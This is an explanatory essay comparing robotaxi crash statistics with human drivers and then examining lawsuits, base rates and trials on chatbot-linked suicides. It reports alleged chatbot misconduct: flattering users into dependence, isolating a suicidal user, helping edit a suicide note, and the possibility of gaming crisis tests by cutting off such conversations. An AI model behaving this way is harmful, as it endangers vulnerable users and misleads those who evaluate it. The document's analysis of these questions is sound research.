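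Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but not the serious-injury rate. It also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. In San Francisco, its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS figure for the wider urban area is 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same allowance for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the crowded central streets where robotaxis spend their time. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its benchmark and about 64 percent below the adjusted IIHS figure. It makes sense to compare downtown driving with downtown driving, but the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on how well the weighting works.

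In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi with a fleet that includes 20-year-old cars without modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims. The age of human-driven cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

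Empty cars are a better reason to discount the figures. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, so there were fewer people to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in the state carry no passenger. If each mile with a passenger therefore takes two miles of driving, and the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the 68 percent reduction in crashes shrinks to about 37 percent, but the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes only to about 90 percent.

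Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its cars led to more crashes. Waymo understates its case, because at a fifth of the human crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive five miles for every human mile they replaced before crashes increased.

### Other companies

This evidence doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe, because other operators don't publish their mileage and nobody outside can calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars until October 2023. The IIHS researchers thought a person would have reported 35 percent of Cruise's incidents to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. They judged the Cruise car to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes, and the Waymo car in 10 of 64. But the companies operated in different places and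 years, and without Cruise's mileage these proportions can't show which was safer.

Waymo's results come from cities with almost no snow and exclude freeway driving. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes.

### Deaths and one near-death

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver had been looking at a phone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. She survived. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes.

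They found no fatal crashes in the companies' reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Since then, at least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco that killed a 27-year-old man. A Tesla going about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes the death of a motorcyclist in Tempe that September, who ran into the back of a Waymo before another car hit the motorcycle. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August death in Dallas, where police said a car had knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

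According to these accounts, none of the three deaths began with a mistake by the Waymo. The man in San Francisco would probably have died if a human-driven car had been waiting at the light, so his death counts equally in the totals for driverless cars and human drivers and does not change the difference between them. The Tempe crash is less clear, because a human driver might have braked differently.

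Who was at fault in a crash is a poor guide to whether a human driver would have made a difference. Of the 45 serious crashes in Understanding AI's review, three happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path, and two of those three were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries. Waymo's cars warn passengers about approaching traffic, but a taxi driver might have told these passengers to wait.

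### How many miles would settle it

Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of it covering n miles without killing anyone would be

P(no deaths) = e^(−n ÷ 100 million)

To be 95 percent confident that a driverless car is no more dangerous than human drivers, an analyst needs it to travel so far without a death that a car as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. At a human rate of one death per 100 million miles, that distance is 100 million × ln 20, or about 300 million miles. At the more exact 2025 rate of one death per 91 million miles, it is about 273 million miles.

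A single death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. Showing that a car is five times as safe, which is roughly what the Chinese survey respondents wanted, would take 1.5 billion miles without a death. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would need more than seven years to drive that far.

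Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance required, but there has been a death, and a national average is the wrong comparison for city streets. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to judge its effect on deaths, but the IIHS data allow a rough test. In Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or one for every 45 million miles. (The rate is higher than the national one partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were in at least two by the end of June. Drivers of average safety would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With a third fatal crash, the figure would be 15 percent.

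Even a convincing result would describe the cars of the past few years. Koopman points out that one bad software update could undo it.

### RAND's case for early release

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same calculation to argue that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles.

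In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, which happened in 2020 in their model, with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in almost all the futures they modelled, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. Slightly safer cars save some lives at once, and they assumed the cars would keep improving. Waymo still cites the study in reply to people who think it should wait.

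Actual deployment followed neither policy. Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, and by the time it had enough data to judge safety, its cars were far more than 10 percent safer than human drivers. But it had so few cars that in the spring of 2026 they drove only about one in every 16,000 American miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed three people over all the miles Waymo has driven, so its cars can't have saved more than a handful of lives so far.

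RAND's model also left out the possibility that a crash would end a programme, as happened at Uber and Cruise. Cars only 10 percent safer than human drivers would have been in nearly as many fatal crashes per mile as ordinary cars, and each crash would have made the news. The case for releasing imperfect driverless cars is much stronger when they are already clearly safer than the average driver.

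### Positive risk balance

The usual minimum standard for an automated vehicle is a positive risk balance, meaning it causes no more harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. In 2017, an ethics commission advising the German transport ministry took a slightly stricter view, that the state should license automated cars only if they were expected to reduce harm. If they were, the commission did not consider the risks that engineers could not remove a reason to keep them off the road.

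The commission was less willing to trade lives within a single crash. It said a car must not use age or sex to choose whom to hit, and must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger. Like Frick, it was more willing to accept deaths when nobody could say in advance who would die.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The first standard is harder to meet than a comparison with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If the alcohol-impaired drivers involved in 30 percent of American road deaths account for only a tiny share of the miles, other drivers have about one death for every 130 million miles, and the distance driverless cars must travel without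 a death to pass the test rises to 390 million miles. Waymo says it can't calculate such a benchmark properly because nobody knows how far impaired people drive.

American law includes no such comparison. Under federal safety law, regulators still look for defects that create an unreasonable risk. Waymo recalled robotaxis after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Federal officials had also opened an investigation in October 2025 into reports that Waymos failed to stop for school buses, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*.

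Koopman argues that recalls leave a gap. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, there would be more crashes but perhaps no single fault to repair, so defect law would have nothing to act on. Requiring a positive risk balance would fill that gap.

### Koopman's schoolchildren

Koopman also thinks a positive risk balance is too weak by itself. He imagines that all American cars become driverless tomorrow and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public would pay far more attention to those children than to the 30,000 people saved, and he thinks it would be right to do so.

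The United States has roughly 50 million schoolchildren, so each would face a risk of about one in 5,000 a year. That is twice the limit Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for risks imposed on the public. An ex ante contractualist could object on behalf of the children, who would be in much more danger, even though most adults would be safer and total deaths had fallen by three-quarters. A utilitarian would have to prefer the driverless cars if the only alternative were to bring back human drivers.

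Returning to human drivers is rarely the only alternative. If engineers knew that their cars ran red lights near schools, they could repair the software or keep the cars out of school zones. The example is therefore a very good argument for making companies fix a known pattern of harm, but a weaker one for returning to human drivers in the meantime, unless the repair would take years.

In a less extreme version, robotaxi passengers face no risk, but three times as many pedestrians die. About 7,500 pedestrians were killed in 2022, so total deaths would fall from 40,000 to about 22,500, but the benefit would go to people who could afford the ride.

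Koopman proposes replacing the single total with a list of minimum requirements. A car that fails one can't make up for it by doing very well on another, but once it meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for perfection. The table compares most of the requirements with Waymo's record.

| Koopman's requirement | Waymo's record |
|---|---|
| No more harm than comparable human-driven cars | Met for injuries; not yet proved for deaths |
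| Avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver | No direct measure; in Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes, its software avoided 82 percent of those that another driver began |
| No significant extra risk for any identifiable group | Far fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists |
| No unresolved defects that would justify a recall | Repeated problems, including construction zones |
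| Obeys road rules, and does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence | Doubtful, given the reports about school buses |
| No added danger from extra traffic or from people leaving public transport | Unknown; many miles are empty |

He would also require companies to follow the industry's safety standards, which American law does not.

On this evidence, Waymo has not shifted danger onto pedestrians, which was the most serious worry. The IIHS study is less reassuring about cyclists, but it included only three cyclist crashes. Most of the failures are in how the cars behave on the road. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even if no child is there, and it would be reckless to wait for an injury before acting.

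A car may fail one of Koopman's requirements and still prevent most serious injuries. Taken literally, the list would keep that car off the road, and the human drivers who took its place would injure more people. The requirements work better as grounds for ordering repairs by a deadline, with suspension for a company that misses it or for a defect likely to kill more people than the cars save.

### Slotkin's public health case

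Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, worries more about the people who die while the public hesitates. He is a neurosurgeon and a senior medical officer at Geisinger, an American healthcare provider. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco. Waymos at dark traffic lights sent remote staff requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer, and some of the cars stopped in the road. Videos spread and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin points out that no Waymo crashed and nobody was injured, while about 115 Americans die in ordinary crashes on an average day. NHTSA's projection for 2025 puts the average nearer 100, but the contrast holds.

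He blames the difference on drivers' overconfidence in their own skill. If Waymo's results last as its service grows, he thinks the effect on public health could rival that of seat belts or the decline in smoking.

If driverless cars did all American driving and cut deaths by 95 percent, they would save almost 35,000 lives a year. Half that reduction would save more than 17,000. But this estimate applies a result for serious injuries on city streets to deaths on rural highways and icy roads, where nobody has comparable data.

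Slotkin and Koopman disagree about the power cut because they count different things. Koopman lists blocked intersections and blocked fire engines among the dangers that robotaxis create for other people. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in any table of Waymo's crashes. Slotkin is right that the stalled cars did no recorded harm that night. But a large fleet that stops all at once could do much more harm in an earthquake, and crash rates from ordinary days are a poor guide to that risk.

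### "I think that society will"

At a technology conference in San Francisco in October 2025, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death in a crash that a robotaxi might have caused, if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," Mawakana replied. She added that the company talks about when such a crash will happen, not whether, and that the challenge was to hold companies to a high enough standard, The Independent reports.

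That same week, a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting local voters decide whether driverless cars could operate there. The reaction is more consistent with the research on identified victims than with Mawakana's confidence.

Two people had already died in crashes involving Waymos when Mawakana spoke, and the service had kept growing. But human drivers seem to have started those crashes, so her prediction has yet to be tested by a death that a Waymo plainly causes. The nearest precedent is the Uber crash, and Uber gave up its programme within three years. Cruise lost its permit over an injury, partly because California regulators said it had not fully told them what happened. Mawakana makes a good point that companies must be open about their crashes to earn the right to operate.

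Whether people will accept such a death is also separate from whether they should. If the car had made everyone on the road safer, including the person it killed, the company could give the family an honest justification, unless it had known about the fault and failed to fix it.

### Testing cars like drugs

David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2017 that regulators approve autonomous systems in stages, the way they approve drugs. A company would begin with simulations and closely supervised trials, move to a small fleet in limited conditions, and expand only as the evidence improved.

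Drug approval is a suitable model for driverless cars in some ways. Regulators approve a drug for particular patients, and they could approve a car for particular streets, speeds and weather. The maker would have to produce the evidence, whereas American regulators now mostly wait for a defect to appear. A company could run a randomised trial by sending some passengers a driverless car and others a human driver. Over 100 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about 21 serious crashes and Waymo's cars about one, so a trial of that size would settle the question for serious injuries. A trial comparing deaths would have to be several times larger.

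Testing driverless cars differs from testing drugs in two important ways. First, pedestrians can't consent to sharing the street with a trial car as patients consent to taking a trial drug, so a trial would need strong evidence beforehand that they would be no worse off. Second, a car's software keeps changing after approval, while a drug stays the same. If each update needed a new trial, cars would keep using the old version, with its known faults, in the meantime. The FDA faces a similar problem with flu vaccines, whose strains change almost every year, and it does not require a full new trial each time. A car regulator could likewise require simulations and a gradual release for ordinary updates, and keep the longer trial process for major changes.

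Slotkin draws a different lesson from medicine. In The New York Times in December 2025, he compared Waymo's results with a trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. He had spent weeks analysing nearly 100 million miles of the company's data, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

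The strength of that argument depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, and at the national rate human drivers would kill about two people over that distance. Stopping the fleet from doubling for a year would therefore lead to at most about two preventable deaths. If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and prevented deaths as well as they seem to prevent serious injuries, the same delay would lead to about 3,500. Because strict staged approval could lead to many more preventable deaths as fleets grow, regulators have a reason to collect the evidence while fleets are small.

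The government does not collect enough data on driverless cars. David Harkey, the president of the insurers' institute, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Drug makers must tell the FDA how much of each product they distribute, but robotaxi companies don't have to disclose their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and place, and to separate those driven with a human supervisor from those driven without one.

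## Can the deaths linked to AI chatbots be weighed against lives saved?

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers because police record crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT have no comparable record, and nobody has counted the deaths they have contributed to or prevented. The evidence consists of lawsuits over particular deaths, figures from the companies, and studies that mostly measured something other than deaths.

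### What the courts have decided

Moen reviewed court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The main cases stood as follows.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (October 2024) | A chatbot caused the death of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived a first challenge in May 2025; the parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 |
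| Raine v. OpenAI and related California cases (from August 2025) | ChatGPT contributed to suicides and psychological harm | One San Francisco court is handling them together; no finding of liability |
| A federal case against OpenAI | ChatGPT played a part in a murder-suicide | In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
| Florida v. OpenAI (June 2026) | ChatGPT contributed to suicides and mass shootings | No ruling |
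| Eight more states v. OpenAI (October 2026) | OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful | No ruling |

Megan Garcia sued after her son died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with invented characters. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not a product. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned alleged defects, such as a lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

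A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the decision did not establish why the boy died. The January 2026 settlement didn't either, and Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days before the case formally ended, and cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

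The facts in the best-known case against OpenAI are in dispute. Adam Raine was 16 when he died, and his parents accuse ChatGPT of coaching him. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts could be true, because the same chat log can contain a hundred good replies and some very harmful ones. His history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but it also puts him among the users whom a bad reply could hurt most.

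In a newer case, the lawyers make the opposite point about the user's history. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, describes a 15-year-old with no record of mental illness who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The lack of a record is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's role than it sounds, because in a CDC study of 27 states, more than half the people who died by suicide in 2015 had no known mental health condition.

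Raine's is one of twelve cases that the San Francisco court has combined. Of the eight discussed in the motion to combine them, five claim wrongful death, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Some lawsuits allege deaths other than suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who blame the chatbot for a plan to reduce their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

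The states' lawsuits against OpenAI may never establish what caused any of these deaths. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public, even if nobody could show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### The base rate

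People who use chatbots would sometimes die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on them. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots every week, and they resemble the world population, then

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

or about 1,700 a week. A change of 1 percent in either direction would mean 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year.

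The assumption that users resemble the world population is certainly wrong in detail. Small children rarely use chatbots, suicide rates differ several-fold between countries, and lonely or distressed people may be more likely than others to confide in a chatbot. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

| Assumption about a billion users | Suicides a year if chatbots have no effect | Each week | A 1 percent change, per year |
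|---|---|---|---|
| A third safer than the world average (6 per 100,000) | 60,000 | 1,150 | 600 |
| Same as the world average (9 per 100,000) | 90,000 | 1,700 | 900 |
| Same as Americans (about 14 per 100,000) | 140,000 | 2,700 | 1,400 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He reasoned that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and about a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of those who died had been using it. He added that the company probably hadn't saved their lives. Everyone in that total had died, so it leaves out anyone a chatbot did save, and there is no way to tell from it which of the 1,500 a chatbot harmed.

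National suicide counts vary too much from year to year to reveal a 1 percent effect. American suicides fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and rose by almost 5 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Comparing suicides before and during a sudden ban doesn't help much either. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Roughly 300 Italians die by suicide in four weeks, and chance alone can raise or lower that number by about 35. Even if everyone in Italy had been using ChatGPT, a change in suicides of less than about 10 percent would probably have gone undetected.

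Lawsuits can't be used to measure the net effect either, because they involve deaths that chatbots may have caused, not deaths they prevented. Suppose chatbots cause 500 suicides a year and prevent 1,400. They would save 900 lives on balance, yet 500 families would have grounds to sue and none of the survivors would. If the numbers were reversed, more families would have grounds to sue, but most bereaved families never do, and some never find the conversations. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June, which is compatible with either case.

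Net deaths should also include causes other than suicide. If a chatbot with a billion users led one in a million each year to get life-saving treatment, it would save 1,000 people, about as many as a 1 percent fall in suicides. Bad medical advice could cancel that out if it killed one user in a million, and nobody has measured either effect.

### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies that share to 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million people a week.

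This doesn't mean that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide each year, according to federal surveys, and some of them will type those thoughts into whatever they use every day. No one can convert the figure into a number of deaths either. At the world average rate, about 1,560 of 900 million users would die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs to ChatGPT that week, more than 850 people would have shown such signs for each one who died.

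Clinicians also struggle to predict who will die by suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is a past attempt, and a chatbot usually has no record of one.

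The figure does show that replies could help or harm people in danger more than a million times a week. Humans can't review all those conversations. A reviewer who read 100 a day would get through 500 in a five-day week, so OpenAI would need about 2,700 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

### Tests of how chatbots respond

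Most published tests send a chatbot messages from an imaginary person in distress and grade the replies. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its newest model behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate for ordinary users.

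Outside tests have been less favorable. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, and found that its guardrails did not work as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers to a hotline or a professional. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found a failure in the feature meant to warn a teenager's parents.

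These are good reasons to repair the product, particularly since OpenAI told parents it had these protections. But a hotline referral is only an indirect measure of safety, much as a shrinking tumour is only an indirect measure of a cancer drug's benefit. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, to Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025, but NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a trained human, and that chatbots don't make that connection.

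A chatbot could also do well on a test by ending every conversation that mentions suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that this may do harm because it abandons someone in a crisis. Some people avoid hotlines because they fear that staff will call the police or that they will be hospitalized against their will. If they are willing to talk only to a chatbot, a refusal leaves them without support.

### Reports of help, and trials

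Some users say that a chatbot kept them alive. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them (3 percent) said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

Those reports deserve the same weight as the families' accounts, and they have the same weakness. Nobody knows what would have happened to the thirty students without Replika, since suicidal crises often pass. A survey of current users also leaves out anyone who died, including any students Replika had made worse.

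A randomised trial avoids both problems. The best-known one tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built to treat mental illness. Michael Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to wait. They reported in 2025 that depression symptoms fell by about half on average among depressed users, much more than in the waiting group.

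The Therabot trial is evidence that a chatbot can help people who are ill. It is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because specialists designed Therabot for this purpose, and staff watched the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger. The trial was also far too small to measure deaths. Even if one participant in 100 would normally die by suicide in a year, only about 0.15 deaths would be expected among 100 people in eight weeks.

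Another trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025, points to a possible harm. About 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who chose to use it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers controlled which version people used but not how long they used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

### What a real weighing would need

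A randomised trial of ordinary users would not settle the question. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in suicides, researchers would need to follow about four million people in each of two groups for a year. To detect a 1 percent change, they would need about 1.7 billion in each group, which is more than the number of people who use chatbots.

A trial among people already in danger could be much smaller. A company could take users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and randomly give half of them its current replies and half a promising alternative, such as an offer to connect them at once with a trained counsellor. Researchers could then check death records. If one in 500 of these users would die within a year under the current replies, detecting a one-fifth drop in deaths would take about 180,000 people in each group, or 360,000 in total. That is about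 a quarter of the number who show such signs in a single week, by NPR's estimate.

Such a trial would be ethical only if experts were uncertain which reply was better, and matching users to death records would need strict privacy protection. The trial would compare two ways of replying, not using a chatbot with not using one. But a company needs that comparison to choose how its product should reply, and the results could save lives whether the product's net effect is good or bad.

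Laura Reiley, a journalist and Sophie Rottenberg's mother, wants OpenAI to give researchers the conversations of users who have died. Her daughter left nearly 1,800 pages of them, and had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. ChatGPT also helped to edit her suicide note. Altman has refused to release such conversations without the users' consent. He said that experts "also aren't sure what to do", as Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Reiley answered that researchers have clearly said they need the data.

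Her argument is stronger. Uncertainty among experts is a reason to let them study the evidence. People who have died can no longer consent, and many privacy laws protect only the living. Researchers have long investigated suicides by interviewing relatives and reading medical records with the family's permission. The conversations may reveal secrets about living people, or things the dead person would not have wanted their family to know, so simply publishing them would be wrong. Researchers could instead read them in a secure setting, and users could choose in advance whether to donate theirs.

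Besides the conversations of the dead, the study needs conversations from similar users who lived, matched for age, country and earlier suicidal thoughts. Reiley believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be right, but Rottenberg might have told nobody even without it. If a chatbot had flattered or isolated 80 percent of the users who died and 80 percent of the matched users who lived, that behaviour would not explain the deaths. If the figure were only 20 percent among those who lived, researchers would have strong reason to suspect the behaviour. They also need to know the order of events, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may give darker replies to a person who is already getting worse.

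Researchers could use this kind of evidence to estimate how much particular behaviours raise or lower the risk. To estimate net deaths, they would also have to know how many people would otherwise have turned to a friend, a hotline, a search engine or nobody.

### Tobacco

Lawyers and journalists often compare the suits against OpenAI with American states' 1990s suits against cigarette makers. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The states suing OpenAI make some similar claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that these states accuse the company of ignoring internal warnings and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Courts may be receptive to such claims. In a social media case, a Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict against Meta and Google for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted as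 a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

The comparison is right that the companies hold evidence the public lacks. Cigarette makers knew more about nicotine than their customers did, and OpenAI can study millions of conversations that outsiders can't see. Lawsuits can make such evidence public. Minnesota's tobacco settlement required the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which historians still use. The Character.AI settlements ended several cases before trial, and the terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. Families are entitled to settle privately, but states could follow Minnesota and insist on disclosure.

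Tobacco is a poor guide to deaths from chatbots. Scientists had shown that smoking kills decades before the states sued, and regular smokers were many times more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. The chatbot lawsuits have come before there is comparable evidence, and any effect on suicide may be small or even beneficial. Chatbots may also save some lives, which cigarettes do not. People who call chatbots the new tobacco are assuming that chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent, which nobody has yet studied properly.

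### Cars

Judge Conway's ruling fits the comparison with cars, because if an app is a product, its maker can be responsible for a dangerous design, as a car maker is for a badly placed fuel tank. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raine family's lawyers argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Treating chatbots as products shifts attention from whether they should exist to which features are dangerous, such as excessive agreement or weak age checks.

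Governments can set standards for those features. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chatbots are also easier to recall than cars. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it within days, whereas a car maker may wait years for owners to bring in their vehicles.

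But NHTSA could connect its standards to deaths by comparing cars with and without a given feature. Nobody knows whether a chatbot that scores 91 percent on a test of how it responds to crises has fewer deaths among its users than one that scores 77. Starting in 2027, California's law will also require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but a high number could mean better detection or more users in crisis.

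Chatbots also produce language, which makes it hard to separate a defect from an idea. Missing age checks are plainly part of the design. But the lawyers for the 15-year-old's family blame conversations that they say convinced him that life was suffering. A bookshop is allowed to sell a 15-year-old books by philosophers who argue the same thing. The lawyers can reply that no book adapts its argument to one unhappy reader for three months. The settlement in Garcia's case left open how far the First Amendment protects such output.

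### Medicines

Many people already use chatbots as a treatment, although nobody has approved them as one. A 2026 study cited by NPR found that as many as one in five American teenagers and young adults use them for mental health. A drug for suicidal patients would need the FDA's approval. But *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group wants Congress to require safety evaluations for minors, with published results, and to create a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but it doesn't ask for drug-style approval.

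Of the three comparisons, only the medical one requires proof of benefits as much as of harms. It also fits the risk of suicide, because the person in danger is usually the person a better reply could help, though this isn't true of the victims of a shooting.

Full drug approval would be a bad fit for a general chatbot. The FDA judges a drug for a stated use, while people ask ChatGPT about homework, recipes, code and grief. Companies release new models every few months, so a trial could easily outlast the version it tested. No feasible trial before release could rule out a small rise in suicides. And if chatbots save lives on balance, keeping them off the market until someone proved this would lead to more deaths.

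Applying the rule only to products that claim to treat illness can backfire. The therapy chatbot app Woebot, which about 1.5 million people had used, shut down in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots, which make no medical claims, didn't have to meet those requirements and stayed available to the same people.

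The rules for drugs already on sale would transfer to chatbots more easily. Regulators could require companies to report every death they learn of that followed a conversation about suicide, give independent researchers access to the records, and test changes to how chatbots respond to users in crisis on some users before giving them to everyone. Reports alone would not be enough, because suicides, like heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, are too common for anyone to tell from a single case whether the product was responsible.
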